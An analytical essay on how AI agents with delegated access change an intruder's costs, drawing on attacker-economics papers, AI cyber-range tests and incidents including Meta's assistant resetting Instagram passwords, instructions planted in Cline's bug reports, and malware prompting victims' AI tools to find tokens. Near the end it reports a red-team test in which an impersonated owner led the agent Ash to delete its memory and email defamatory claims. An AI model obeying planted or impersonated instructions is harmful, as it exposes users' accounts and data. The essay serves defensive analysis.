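Some products are designed to let users get information through an agent that they can't access themselves. In Claude Tag, an administrator can connect a channel to a service through an account set up for Claude. Everyone in the channel then gets the same access, and Anthropic states that Claude can summarise a document even if the person asking can't open it. Administrators can limit what Claude can access from each channel.

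In other cases, the wider access comes from the person who built the agent. Microsoft (2026) lists this among ten common mistakes by organisations that use Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. An employee builds an agent that logs in to other services with their own credentials, perhaps because that was convenient for testing, and then shares it. Everyone who uses the agent inherits the builder's permissions. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) quotes a governance professional in healthcare who worries that a colleague with access to patients' records could build an agent and share it, giving that access to someone without clearance.

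An administrator can stop Copilot Studio agents from using their builders' credentials, so that each user has to sign in to the connected service. The agent then can't do anything the user lacks permission to do. But Microsoft warns that agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working under this setting, because no user is present to sign in. If the user is already signed in to the service, the agent may reuse that session, so an intruder who holds Maria's session might never see a login prompt.

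An intruder in Maria's account can also use shared agents, as well as the one she normally uses. Microsoft finds agents that their builders have shared with a whole organisation, and others that people have forgotten but can still call. To work out what an intruder could do through Maria's account, the company would have to count every agent she can use, including some she has never heard of.

The claim that agents only inherit existing access is weakest here, because Maria's login had no path to the board's papers until the company gave her the agent. An administrator who reviewed only her own permissions would find nothing wrong. Cosgrove or Singh could answer that somebody had already given the service account too many rights, and it is true that the excess access already existed in the organisation as a whole.

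### Targets that neither the user nor the agent can reach

Finally, suppose the intruder wants the customer database, which neither Maria nor any agent available to her can open. Asking the agent for the data will fail, so the intruder has to take over another account, find a password or exploit a software flaw, much as they would have before agents existed.

The agent could still help the attacker prepare. Maria's email and chats may show who runs the database and which colleague approves access to it, but the attacker would still have to deceive those people. Storm-2949 took over several accounts partly because each gave access to different folders, and it would have needed the other accounts even with an agent limited to its user's rights.

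The table compares the arrangements.

| What the agent can open | Added reach | Search saved in | Lateral movement still needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five of Maria's systems | Pension site | Email, files, chat, payroll | Customer database |
| Email and chat only | None | Email, chat | Pension site, customer database |
| Four company systems, contracts archive and board papers, through a shared account | Contracts archive, board papers | Email, files, chat, payroll | Pension site, customer database |

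### Which steps an agent can remove

Reco's article claims that an agent skips all the stages of an intrusion "by default", but Maria's case suggests a more mixed result.

| Stage in Reco's list | What an agent changes for an intruder in its user's account |
|---|---|
| Initial access | Nothing. The intruder must first take over the login. |
| Persistence | Little. The intruder needs to keep the login in order to keep instructing the agent, although a task already under way might finish without them. |
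| Reconnaissance | Much of the search disappears within the agent's reach. |
| Lateral movement | The intruder avoids a separate login wherever the agent already holds a working token. |
| Privilege escalation | Nothing if the agent has only its user's rights. If it has wider rights, the intruder may not need this stage. |
| Exfiltration | The agent can find and collect the data, but the intruder still has to get it out. |

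How much the last stage matters depends on what the intruder wants. Someone looking for the terms of a planned merger can read the agent's summary on the screen and leave. A summary is of limited use if the plan is to take 77 gigabytes and demand a ransom, as the jewellery retailer's attackers allegedly did, because the intruder still has to copy the files in bulk. Ordinary software already does that well.

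## How does this alter the attacker's costs and returns?

Even if an intruder still has to copy the files out, an agent can spare them hours of reading. What those hours are worth to a criminal depends on what the search would otherwise cost and what the data will fetch. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, set out a simple model for attackers who want money:

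value = profit per exploit × number of victims − cost of finding and building the exploit

An exploit in this model is a way of breaking in, typically through a software flaw. The attacker pays once to find and build it, then can use it on any number of people. If that costs $10,000 and each victim brings in $5, the attacker needs 2,000 victims to break even. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to find than one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers concentrate on popular software.

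### Many victims or a thorough search

The cost of the work after a break-in should be subtracted from "profit per exploit", because the attacker has to repeat that work for each victim. Suppose a blackmailer could make $200 from the contents of Maria's mailbox but would have to pay someone $300 to read it. The blackmailer would lose $100, and another $100 on each similar mailbox.

Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers have had to choose between breadth and depth. Mass ransomware is a typical broad attack. Almost everyone wants their files back, so attackers can use the same program on every victim without reading the files. In a deep attack, skilled people spend their time on one valuable target, such as a bank. Most people are not worth that much effort, which has protected them from targeted attacks.

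A language model could remove the choice, because it can read each victim's files and adapt the attack without a person doing the work. The paper adds that a criminal can tolerate a model's mistakes, since an attacker whose attempts fail 10% of the time loses only about 10% of the value. This is true for an attacker with thousands of interchangeable victims, but an intruder inside a single company has more to lose, because a mistake might set off an alarm.

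### Two experiments from 2025

Carlini and colleagues compared language models with a conventional tool that companies use to find sensitive data before it leaks, testing both on about half a million emails sent and received by 150 Enron employees. The conventional tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of what it flagged was correct.

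The conventional tool processed the emails for $1.50, while the cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100. The paper estimates that the extra expense paid off if a password was worth more than $0.40, excluding the labour of removing false results. It warns against drawing strong conclusions from the number of passwords, because people emailed passwords more often in Enron's day.

A harder test was to find material for blackmail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given all of one employee's emails and asked to describe the people he wrote to, and it worked out that he was having an affair with a colleague. Running that model over the whole email collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

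The paper concluded that its attacks were probably too expensive to be profitable "for now". The password search cost between 40 and 67 cents per employee, and the blackmail search perhaps $20 or $30. Those sums matter to someone who has infected a million home computers and hopes to make a few dollars from each, but would hardly have mattered to the intruders who allegedly demanded $8 million from the jewellery retailer.

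The other experiment tested whether a model could use a stolen login. The researchers set up a test Facebook account, gave its login cookies to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked the model to read the account's conversations, look at its pictures and message a particular person. Gemini completed all three tasks with each of three methods: sending web requests from a command line, running an automated browser, and controlling a mouse and keyboard. It had to correct some early mistakes in the automated browser.

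This was one account on one website, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. It also didn't use an agent belonging to the victim. An attacker with a stolen session could already have their own model do the clicking and reading.

### What has changed since

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text. The newest models are not necessarily cheaper per token. Falcon Internet, a technology vendor, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. The amount of work an attacker can get for a given sum has changed more than the price per token.

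Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. The attack begins after the first break-in, so the ranges test much of the work that an intruder in Maria's account would have to do. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in tests reported in May 2026.

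The institute also published costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these models as well as the cheapest.

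In December 2026 the institute reported results on a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A defended company would be harder to attack, but $50 is very little for work of this kind.

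The other terms in the formula are changing too. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that tries to build exploits for known types of software flaw. Using GLM-5.3, it succeeded in 157 of 869 test cases at an average of $20.91 per case, or about $116 for each success. Some attacks cost far more. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that brokers pay millions of dollars for complete, dependable attacks on modern phones and browsers, and argues that the price of these attacks won't simply fall to the cost of running a model.

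Attackers who take over identities often don't need a software flaw. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating an email tailored to one person's social media posts at under one cent. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model runs an entire ransomware attack for about $0.70. At that price, the paper argues, criminals could profit from small victims they would once have ignored.

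Criminals have been slower to change than the test results might suggest. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found little evidence that AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. Skilled members used it for routine programming, while beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts. The clearest effects were in work that criminals had already automated, such as running social media bots. The study leaves out organised crime groups and governments, and it appeared in March 2026, before the strongest results above.

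*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed model than Carlini's, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Cybersecurity experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated how AI would change each factor. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small companies but made little difference for large ones. That fits the idea that cheap labour makes poorer victims worth attacking. Lateral movement was not among the three stages where the estimates showed AI helping most. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

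### The victim's agent or the attacker's own model

If Maria has an agent, the intruder gets a model that is already connected to her systems, and her employer pays for its use. In Carlini's formula this raises the profit per exploit, because the attacker spends less on each victim after breaking in. It doesn't reduce the cost of breaking in.

The obvious objection is that the attacker can use their own model. To see how much difference that makes, suppose a criminal spends $5,000 to take over 20 employees' accounts. Each login opens data worth $1,000. Searching an account by hand costs $1,500 in labour. The criminal's own model does it for $50, about the cost of the quickest run on Zero Energy, and the victim's agent does it for nothing. In the last row, the agent can also open a system that the login can't, which holds another $500 worth of data. All the figures are invented apart from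 the comparison with Zero Energy.

| How the criminal searches | Data per account | Search per account | Total after the $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $1,000 | $1,500 | −$15,000 |
| With their own model | $1,000 | $50 | $14,000 |
| With the victim's agent, same reach | $1,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| With the victim's agent, added reach | $1,500 | $0 | $25,000 |

Replacing human labour with any AI model turns the criminal's loss into a profit. Using the victim's agent instead of the criminal's own model saves only another $1,000, but the agent's wider access is worth $10,000 because it can open data that the criminal's model couldn't open with the stolen login.

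A capable model might still find another route to that data. In a separate exercise, the AI Security Institute used models to look for weaknesses in its own computing environment. One model found a series of steps that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data, using less than £150 (roughly $200) in tokens. If the criminal in the example had to spend $200 per account this way, the total return would be $20,000, which is less than with the victim's agent but still good. The institute's experience also suggests that tokens are only part of the cost. Using models to analyse its source code became the most labour-intensive approach, because its most experienced engineers had to pick the important reports out of the noise.

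The victim's agent has some advantages over the attacker's own model that the table doesn't show. Carlini and colleagues note that sending documents over the network to an outside model slows the attacker down and gives defenders something to detect. An agent that the company has approved makes such transfers every day, so the attacker's transfers are less likely to stand out.

Some attackers may be able to avoid the transfer by using a model already on the victim's computer. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) experiments with the small language model built into Google's Chrome browser. With a local model, the attacker doesn't need an account that an AI company could close, and sends no traffic to the company's servers. The model uses the victim's computing power, but it isn't connected to email or payroll. It therefore saves the attacker some searching without giving them access to anything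 more.

Safeguards also make an attacker's own model less convenient. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its rules on hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can switch to a downloadable model, but the AI Security Institute found that these were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Refusals probably matter less for reading documents, because a request to summarise some contracts looks harmless.

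### The chance of being noticed

Carlini's formula has no term for getting caught, although an intruder may care more about that than about a $50 bill. Suppose an intruder needs eight steps to find and collect some data, and each step independently has a 10% chance of being noticed. The chance that nobody notices any of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 43%. The chance that somebody notices at least one is therefore:

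1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57%

If two requests to an agent achieve the same thing, and each has a 10% chance of being noticed, the chance that at least one is noticed is 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%. If being noticed always ended the theft, the intruder's expected takings would nearly double, from 43% to 81% of the data's value.

The steps are unlikely to be independent, however, because the same people and software usually watch all of them. Suppose that on half of all days nobody looks at the logs, and on the other half each step has a 20% chance of being noticed. The average is still 10% per step, but the chance of noticing an eight-step intrusion falls to about 42%, while the chance of noticing two requests barely changes, at 18%. The agent still helps the intruder, but by less than in the first calculation.

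Dependence can also work against the intruder. One alert may lead the security team to examine everything else the account has done, which makes the remaining steps riskier. Murray and colleagues allow for some dependence in their model by estimating each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded. They also say that there is little data on how often individual steps succeed. Attackers publish little about their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they detect.

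Some steps are also easier to detect than others. Security Today (2026) reports a test by the security company Simbian, in which 11 language models searched realistic records for evidence of attacks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 63% of the evidence for the stage at which attackers prepare their tools and accounts, but only 25% for the stage at which they collect data. Simbian sells AI for security teams, and the test measured AI models, not human analysts. Even so, a gap that large makes it hard to believe that the same 10% figure applies to every step.

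Two requests to an agent might be easier to notice than eight ordinary steps. An intruder who looks through a staff directory and opens a few shared folders leaves log entries much like those employees leave all day. If the intruder instead asks an agent for every employee's salary and bank details, the purpose is plain from the request, and that one log entry could be enough to raise suspicion. In the example with independent steps, the two approaches are equally risky if each request to the agent has a 34% chance of being noticed. If the chance is higher, searching by hand is less risky.

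Two requests to the agent may also leave more than two events in the logs. To answer one question, an agent might search the mailbox, the file store and the chat, and each service could record several calls. This helps the company only if it keeps those records and can tell the agent's calls from Maria's.

Some intruders already start taking data within minutes. If an agent finds the data in two minutes, an alert that someone reads an hour later will help the investigation but may not prevent the theft.

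### What stolen access sells for

If criminals value connected agents, a stolen login that comes with one should sell for more than a similar login without one. There is no good public data on whether it does. Most available prices are for using a model, not for access to the systems connected to someone's agent.

*Free tokens for sale*, by the login software company Okta, describes sellers who offer access to AI models at 70% to 90% below the subscription price. One service, Poison Claude, pooled accounts that had received free credits, which let it charge 5% to 15% of the official price per token. It had fewer than 900 users. The sellers are not very reliable. Some advertise a leading model and deliver a cheaper one, and one seller's offer of a $40 AI video account that would become a paid membership was a fraud. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes part of the demand for discounted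 access to researchers and students who can't afford the official price or live in countries where AI companies don't offer their models.

In August 2026, criminals released data stolen from 5,871 infected computers as a free sample to attract subscribers. Okta examined the data in *Signing in without actually signing in* and found 561 login tokens for Anthropic's services, 164 of them unexpired, and 24 working API keys for various AI services. Okta gives no price per account, but it reports victims' losses from such thefts: a software architect was billed $25,000, an AI testing organisation lost $600,000 in credits, and another organisation lost nearly $1 million.

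Those losses came from people running models at someone else's expense. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, adds that a stolen AI account makes other crimes harder to trace. Neither benefit depends on what the account can access. An intruder who asks Maria's agent a few questions about payroll would add very little to the bill, so a spending limit that stops the resale of AI access probably wouldn't stop this intruder.

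Older figures don't help much. An undated TechRadar article, *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web*, puts the price of stolen credentials at about $15. Constella's *The Rise of Service-Centric Credential Compilations* calls a compromised ChatGPT account "far more valuable" than access to a traditional web service, because of the company documents it may contain. The claim is plausible, but Constella sells protection against stolen identities, and a price would be better evidence.

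Prices for access to whole companies are too unstable to show how a connected agent changes the value of an employee's account. Stingrai's *Dark Web Data Pricing 2026* (2026) cites an average sale price of $2,700 from one report by the security company Rapid7 and an average base price of $113,275 from a Rapid7 update covering the second half of 2025. It attributes the jump largely to upheaval among criminal forums. A useful comparison would need prices for the accounts of similar employees at similar companies, some with a connected agent and some without.

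## What do public incidents show?

Incident reports may show whether attackers have used a connected agent, even though criminal prices don't show whether they value one. Attackers have misused other people's AI tools, but they started with very different levels of access. Some could only chat with a company's agent, while others had malware on a victim's computer or a stolen token. Whether the agent spared them any lateral movement depends largely on what they controlled at the start.

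### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it was rolling out an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram to resolve problems from start to finish, including resetting passwords. It had also begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada. Users had long complained that they couldn't reach a human when they lost an account, according to Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026).

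That spring, attackers found that they could open a support chat about someone else's Instagram account and give the assistant a new email address. The system then sent that address a message that let them set a new password. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method, which pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. In it, the attacker also seems to have made the connection appear to come from near the account owner's home.

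The victims included the cosmetics retailer Sephora, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, and the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017. Some attackers posted political messages. Others wanted the account names, because short ones sell for high prices. The hackers behind the video said the names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars.

#### Dates and numbers

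Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. Instructions began to spread on Telegram that day, so the publicity may have alerted the company. The first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, followed on 1 June, and Meta said the same day that it had fixed the problem. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

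The Maine filing lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of whom lived in Maine. In a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta explained that this figure counts users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls the figure an upper bound because some of the people who reset a password and logged in may have been the real owners.

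Internal documents seen by the New York Times give a larger figure of about 34,000 affected accounts, and show that attackers got into 20,000 of them (Isaac and Tan, 2026, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*). The other 14,000 may be accounts where someone triggered a reset but couldn't log in. The attackers changed the username on more than 3,500 accounts.

#### What went wrong

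In its letter, Meta says the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate piece of code, which failed to check whether the email address in a request matched the one on the account. The system sent reset links to unfamiliar addresses when it should have rejected them. Anyone with such a link could choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. The hackers who released the video also said their method failed on accounts with two-factor authentication.

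Outside experts put more of the blame on the design. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Ian Goldin, a researcher at Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick.

Meta's explanation and Westnedge's criticism are compatible. A few lines of ordinary code can compare two email addresses, and the result doesn't depend on what anyone tells a chatbot. If that check had worked, an attacker couldn't have got a link by persuading the assistant. Once it failed, almost the only safeguard left was the model's judgement about who was asking, which is hard to make from a chat. Goldin's comparison is less convincing here because, by Meta's account, the attackers didn't have to trick the model into doing anything unusual,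 since sending reset links was its job.

Some experts Reuters consulted call the attack prompt injection. Willison (2026), commenting on the 404 Media report in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thinks it hardly qualifies. He seems right, since the attackers hid no instructions in anything the assistant read and asked for what they wanted in a chat meant for such requests. "Confused deputy" is a better description, because Meta's system had the authority to send reset links and used it for people who had no right to the accounts.

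Another of Meta's AI systems might have been expected to detect the takeovers. In its March announcement, Meta said that software in early tests had stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Many of the Instagram takeovers must have shown similar signs, at least where the attackers changed the username. It is unclear whether the software was monitoring these accounts. If it was, an attacker who seemed to connect from the owner's home town would not have triggered the new-location sign.

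#### The fix

Meta says that it shut off the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, disabled the faulty code path and cancelled every reset link the path had generated. It required a security check before anyone could log in to a potentially affected account, and told the owners to choose new passwords. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

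According to the internal documents that Isaac and Tan quote, Meta staff agreed to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and to leave all other products on. Meta had some reason to continue with automated support, since it credits its automated agents with a 30% rise last year in the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts.

### Comparison with a human help desk

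In the attack on the jewellery retailer, callers allegedly persuaded support staff to reset three accounts within two or three hours. Attackers took over up to 20,225 accounts through Meta's system in 44 days, an average of up to about 460 a day. These attackers didn't have to sound like the account owners, and others could copy the method from a video once someone had found the flaw.

In the Meta incident, a second factor still protected people because the link changed only the password. The retailer's help desk allegedly reset second factors as well. A company that automates its help desk could likewise let the assistant reset passwords but never second factors, although people who lose their phones would then need help elsewhere.

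Meta could also stop the resets everywhere by disabling one tool, whereas a company whose support staff are too trusting has to retrain all of them. Some victims told 404 Media that they had no way to take their problem to a human, but Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that she got her account back in five to ten minutes.

The attackers did not use the victim's agent in either case. At Meta, they started with no account, and the agent belonged to Meta. They used its authority to compromise identities, whereas the claim about Maria's agent concerns what an intruder can do after an identity is compromised. Because of Meta's agent, the attackers didn't need to steal a login, which is the initial access stage in Reco's list, but the agent did not replace lateral movement. Many of them had no need to move further because they wanted the account's name or its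 audience. Meta's letter lists connected accounts and linked services among the things that intruders could have reached, but the company doesn't know what they looked at.

One kind of attack could lead to the other. If Maria's employer let a similar assistant reset staff logins, an intruder could use a bug like Meta's to take over her account and, through it, her own agent.

### Text planted for an agent: Cline

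The February 2026 attack on the coding assistant Cline began instead with a compromised publishing token. On 17 February, someone used the token to release an altered version of Cline on npm, a public library from which programmers download software packages. The altered version also installed OpenClaw, the agent that Reco uses as its main example. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times.

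Those facts are established, but how the attacker got the token is partly inference. Eight days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had published a weakness in the way Cline's developers handled bug reports. They had an AI agent read and sort each new report, and anyone on the internet could write instructions into a report's title. Schneider cites this route as an example of movement through an agent. The timing makes it likely that the attacker used it, but doesn't prove it.

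Even if the attacker did take this route, the agent's authority wasn't enough to publish, because the process in which it sorted bug reports didn't hold the publishing token. According to Khan's analysis, an attacker would have had to use that process to tamper with stored files that a separate release process later picked up, and then steal the token from the release process. That is a form of lateral movement, from one automated process to another with more power. The agent would have given the attacker a way in, and the poor separation between the two processes would have let the attacker reach the token.

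SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a research finding, so it doesn't belong in a count of attacks. Such findings help show what an attacker could do, but showing that an attack has happened requires incident reports.

### Malware that used the victim's AI tools

QUIETVAULT is a credential stealer, malware that collects passwords, keys and tokens from infected computers. In August 2025 attackers hid it in Nx, a package that programmers use to build software, and the malware ran when people installed the package. According to Mandiant, it checked each machine for AI command-line tools, which let programmers give an agent instructions in a text window. If it found one, it used ready-made prompts to make the tool search for configuration files. In one case Mandiant investigated, this helped the malware find and steal tokens for npm and for GitHub, a service where programmers store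 code.

Of the incidents here, this one is closest to an intruder using Maria's agent. The attackers' malware ran on the victim's computer and gave instructions to the victim's own AI tool. This mostly saved the attackers the work of searching. The malware was already running on the machine, so it could probably have opened the same files itself, and credential stealers have long searched the places where programs usually keep passwords. But an AI tool may also recognise a key left in an unexpected folder.

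Wiz's *Exploitation of s1ngularity exposed cloud keys for lateral movement* describes how a group known as UNC6426 used one of the stolen tokens to explore the victim's GitHub environment. The group then ran a legitimate tool to extract more secrets from the systems that build and release the victim's software. From there it entered the victim's Amazon cloud. It went from a programmer's computer to full control of the cloud environment within about 72 hours.

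So the AI tool helped the attackers before they moved to another system, but they still had to make each move themselves. The delegated authority that helped them most came from the victim's Amazon cloud settings and didn't involve a language model. To release software automatically, the victim had set up its cloud to accept identities verified by GitHub, and the attackers used this arrangement to obtain temporary credentials. Removing every AI tool from its programmers' computers would not have closed this path from GitHub to its cloud.

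### More than 90 organisations

Misuse of this kind extends beyond QUIETVAULT. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 attackers put malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations and used the tools to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency.

The number suggests that attackers already misuse victims' AI tools more than occasionally, but it supports few other conclusions. It doesn't show whether the malicious prompts were delivered through malware, through hidden text or by typing them into a stolen account. One campaign against a popular package such as Nx could account for many of the organisations. The total also doesn't show how often the commands worked, so an organisation where a tool produced a useless command may count the same as one that lost its passwords. Nor does it show whether the commands saved the attackers from having to enter a second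 system.

CrowdStrike also describes attackers who published malicious AI servers that impersonated trusted services to intercept sensitive data. In principle, this could make lateral movement unnecessary. If Maria connected her agent to a fake document service and asked it to convert a payroll file, the agent would send the file to the attacker, who would not need to enter the company's systems. However, the attacker would get only what Maria or her agent sent, and couldn't search for other files, such as the board's minutes.

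Other attackers bring their own model. Fancy Bear, a group linked to Russia, used malware called LAMEHUG, which relies on a language model to explore a victim's systems and collect documents. An intruder might give much the same work to Maria's agent, but LAMEHUG doesn't require her to have one. In July 2026, AI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and they also had to move between systems.

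CrowdStrike's best-known figure on AI is an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled" adversaries in 2025. These are mostly groups that, like Fancy Bear, use AI themselves, for instance to write scripts or invent false identities. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often attackers used a victim's agent. It would also rise if busy groups adopted AI, even if AI had no effect on whether their attacks succeeded.

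### Stolen tokens: Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many connected it to Salesforce, the online service where they kept their customer records, so that it could look people up and save new enquiries. Each connection relied on a token, and Salesloft, which owns Drift, held the tokens for all its customers.

In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy records from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. They also searched the records for passwords and keys that might open other systems, since people sometimes paste them into support requests. They had stolen the tokens by breaking into Salesloft's GitHub account and then into the cloud environment where Drift ran.

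Here delegated authority did replace lateral movement, at least inside the customers' organisations. The attackers didn't have to deceive a customer's employees or work their way through its network, because each token gave direct access to the records. They had done the slow work once, at Salesloft, and it gave them access to data at hundreds of companies. Mandiant describes a broader pattern in which attackers break into an online software supplier, steal its keys and tokens, and use them to take its customers' data.

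The attackers used the chat assistant's tokens directly, without having to give the assistant any instructions. A simple program that copied web forms into Salesforce would have been just as useful to them if it had the same permissions. The theft is good evidence that broad, long-lived tokens are dangerous, but weaker evidence of any danger specific to AI agents, except that companies may give agents more tokens than they would give other software.

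The table sorts the incidents by what the attackers controlled before the agent or its tokens came into play.

| What the attackers controlled | Incident | What an agent or its tokens gave them | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat with a company's support agent | Meta | The accounts themselves | Mostly unnecessary for what they wanted |
| Text that an agent reads | Cline (probable route) | A way into an automated process | Still needed to reach the publishing token |
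| Malware on a programmer's computer | QUIETVAULT | Help in finding tokens | Still needed to reach GitHub and the cloud |
| Tokens held by a supplier | Salesloft Drift | Direct access to customer records | Needed at Salesloft, but not at its customers |
| Employees' accounts | Storm-2949 | Nothing, as the intruders used no agent of the victim's | Still needed |

### Intruders in an employee's account

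Storm-2949 and the help-desk attackers could act as a legitimate employee, as in the claim about Maria's agent. But no intruder in these cases is reported to have taken over an employee's account and then given instructions to that employee's assistant. CrowdStrike also doesn't mention an assistant in its case of an intruder who stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

Such attacks may have happened without being detected or reported. An investigator often can't tell an agent's actions from its user's in the logs. The best evidence would be the questions the intruder typed, but the company may not have kept them, or not for long enough. Mandiant warns that some espionage intrusions have lasted nearly 400 days, while companies commonly delete their logs after 90. Victims also have little reason to publish such details, and a notice like the one Meta filed in Maine has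 no field for whether the intruder used an AI tool.

However, intruders may not have needed an AI assistant's help. A group that can begin copying data within five minutes of taking over an account probably already knows where to look, perhaps because it repeatedly attacks the same few business applications. An assistant would be more useful to a group like Storm-2949, which had to search an unfamiliar organisation. If this is right, the first well-documented case will probably involve such a group and a victim that keeps detailed records of what people ask its agents to do.

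### Mandiant's judgement on 2025

Mandiant's investigations give a broader view than any single incident. Its investigators found that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures, so Mandiant judges that 2025 was not the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. But it reports that attackers increasingly use AI to be more productive, especially early in an attack, when they research targets, write deceptive messages and develop malware.

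Mandiant's judgement is compatible with CrowdStrike's announcement because the two companies are measuring different things. CrowdStrike counts attacks by groups that use AI and organisations where someone misused an AI tool, while Mandiant assesses what caused the breaches. The Nx victims could appear in CrowdStrike's count, and Mandiant could still attribute the breach to a poisoned software package and excessive trust between GitHub and Amazon's cloud. Mandiant's restraint is a little more persuasive than CrowdStrike's slogan because both companies sell protection against attacks that involve AI.

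The judgement is also narrow. It is mainly about why intruders succeed, and an agent in a compromised account would usually matter only after they had got in. Suppose an intruder phoned Maria's help desk, obtained a new password and had her agent collect the payroll files in two minutes. Mandiant could fairly attribute that breach to human failure, even though the agent had done most of the searching.

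Mandiant's report also covers only investigations from 2025. The attacks on Cline and Meta's assistant came later, as did the models that took over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Yet the Meta case might not have changed Mandiant's conclusion. If Meta's explanation is right, strangers got into thousands of accounts because ordinary code failed to compare two email addresses, which is as good an example of a systemic failure as any in the report.

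## Can an agent tell that its user has been replaced?

An intruder who has fooled the help desk and logged in as Maria still has to instruct an agent that may have worked with her for months. It would be useful if the agent could detect that someone else was typing. Its chances of doing so depend on whether the impostor is outside her account or inside it.

A stranger without access to Maria's account can only claim to be her, perhaps by writing to the agent from another address or in a shared chat. The agent, or the software around it, can check that claim against something the stranger doesn't control, such as the record of which account sent the message. Meta's support assistant failed because its system skipped this kind of check.

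An intruder inside Maria's real session doesn't have to claim anything. The password, second factor and session token are all valid, so only the intruder's behaviour, including where they connect from and what they ask for, can give them away.

### A stranger who uses the owner's name

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents in a live test environment. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had their own email accounts, files and virtual machines. People mostly talked to them through Discord, a chat service. One agent, Ash, belonged to a man named Chris.

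Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the researcher's Discord ID, which doesn't change with the display name, didn't match Chris's.

Still using the name Chris, the researcher opened a new private channel, where Ash could not access the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded there. Ash accepted the display name and the tone of the messages as proof of identity. It complied with a request to shut down and deleted the files holding its memory, its tool settings and its records of the people it had dealt with. The impostor also renamed the agent and reassigned administrative access to it. In a later experiment, a researcher posing as Chris in the same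 way described an invented emergency, and Ash emailed defamatory claims about someone to its entire mailing list.

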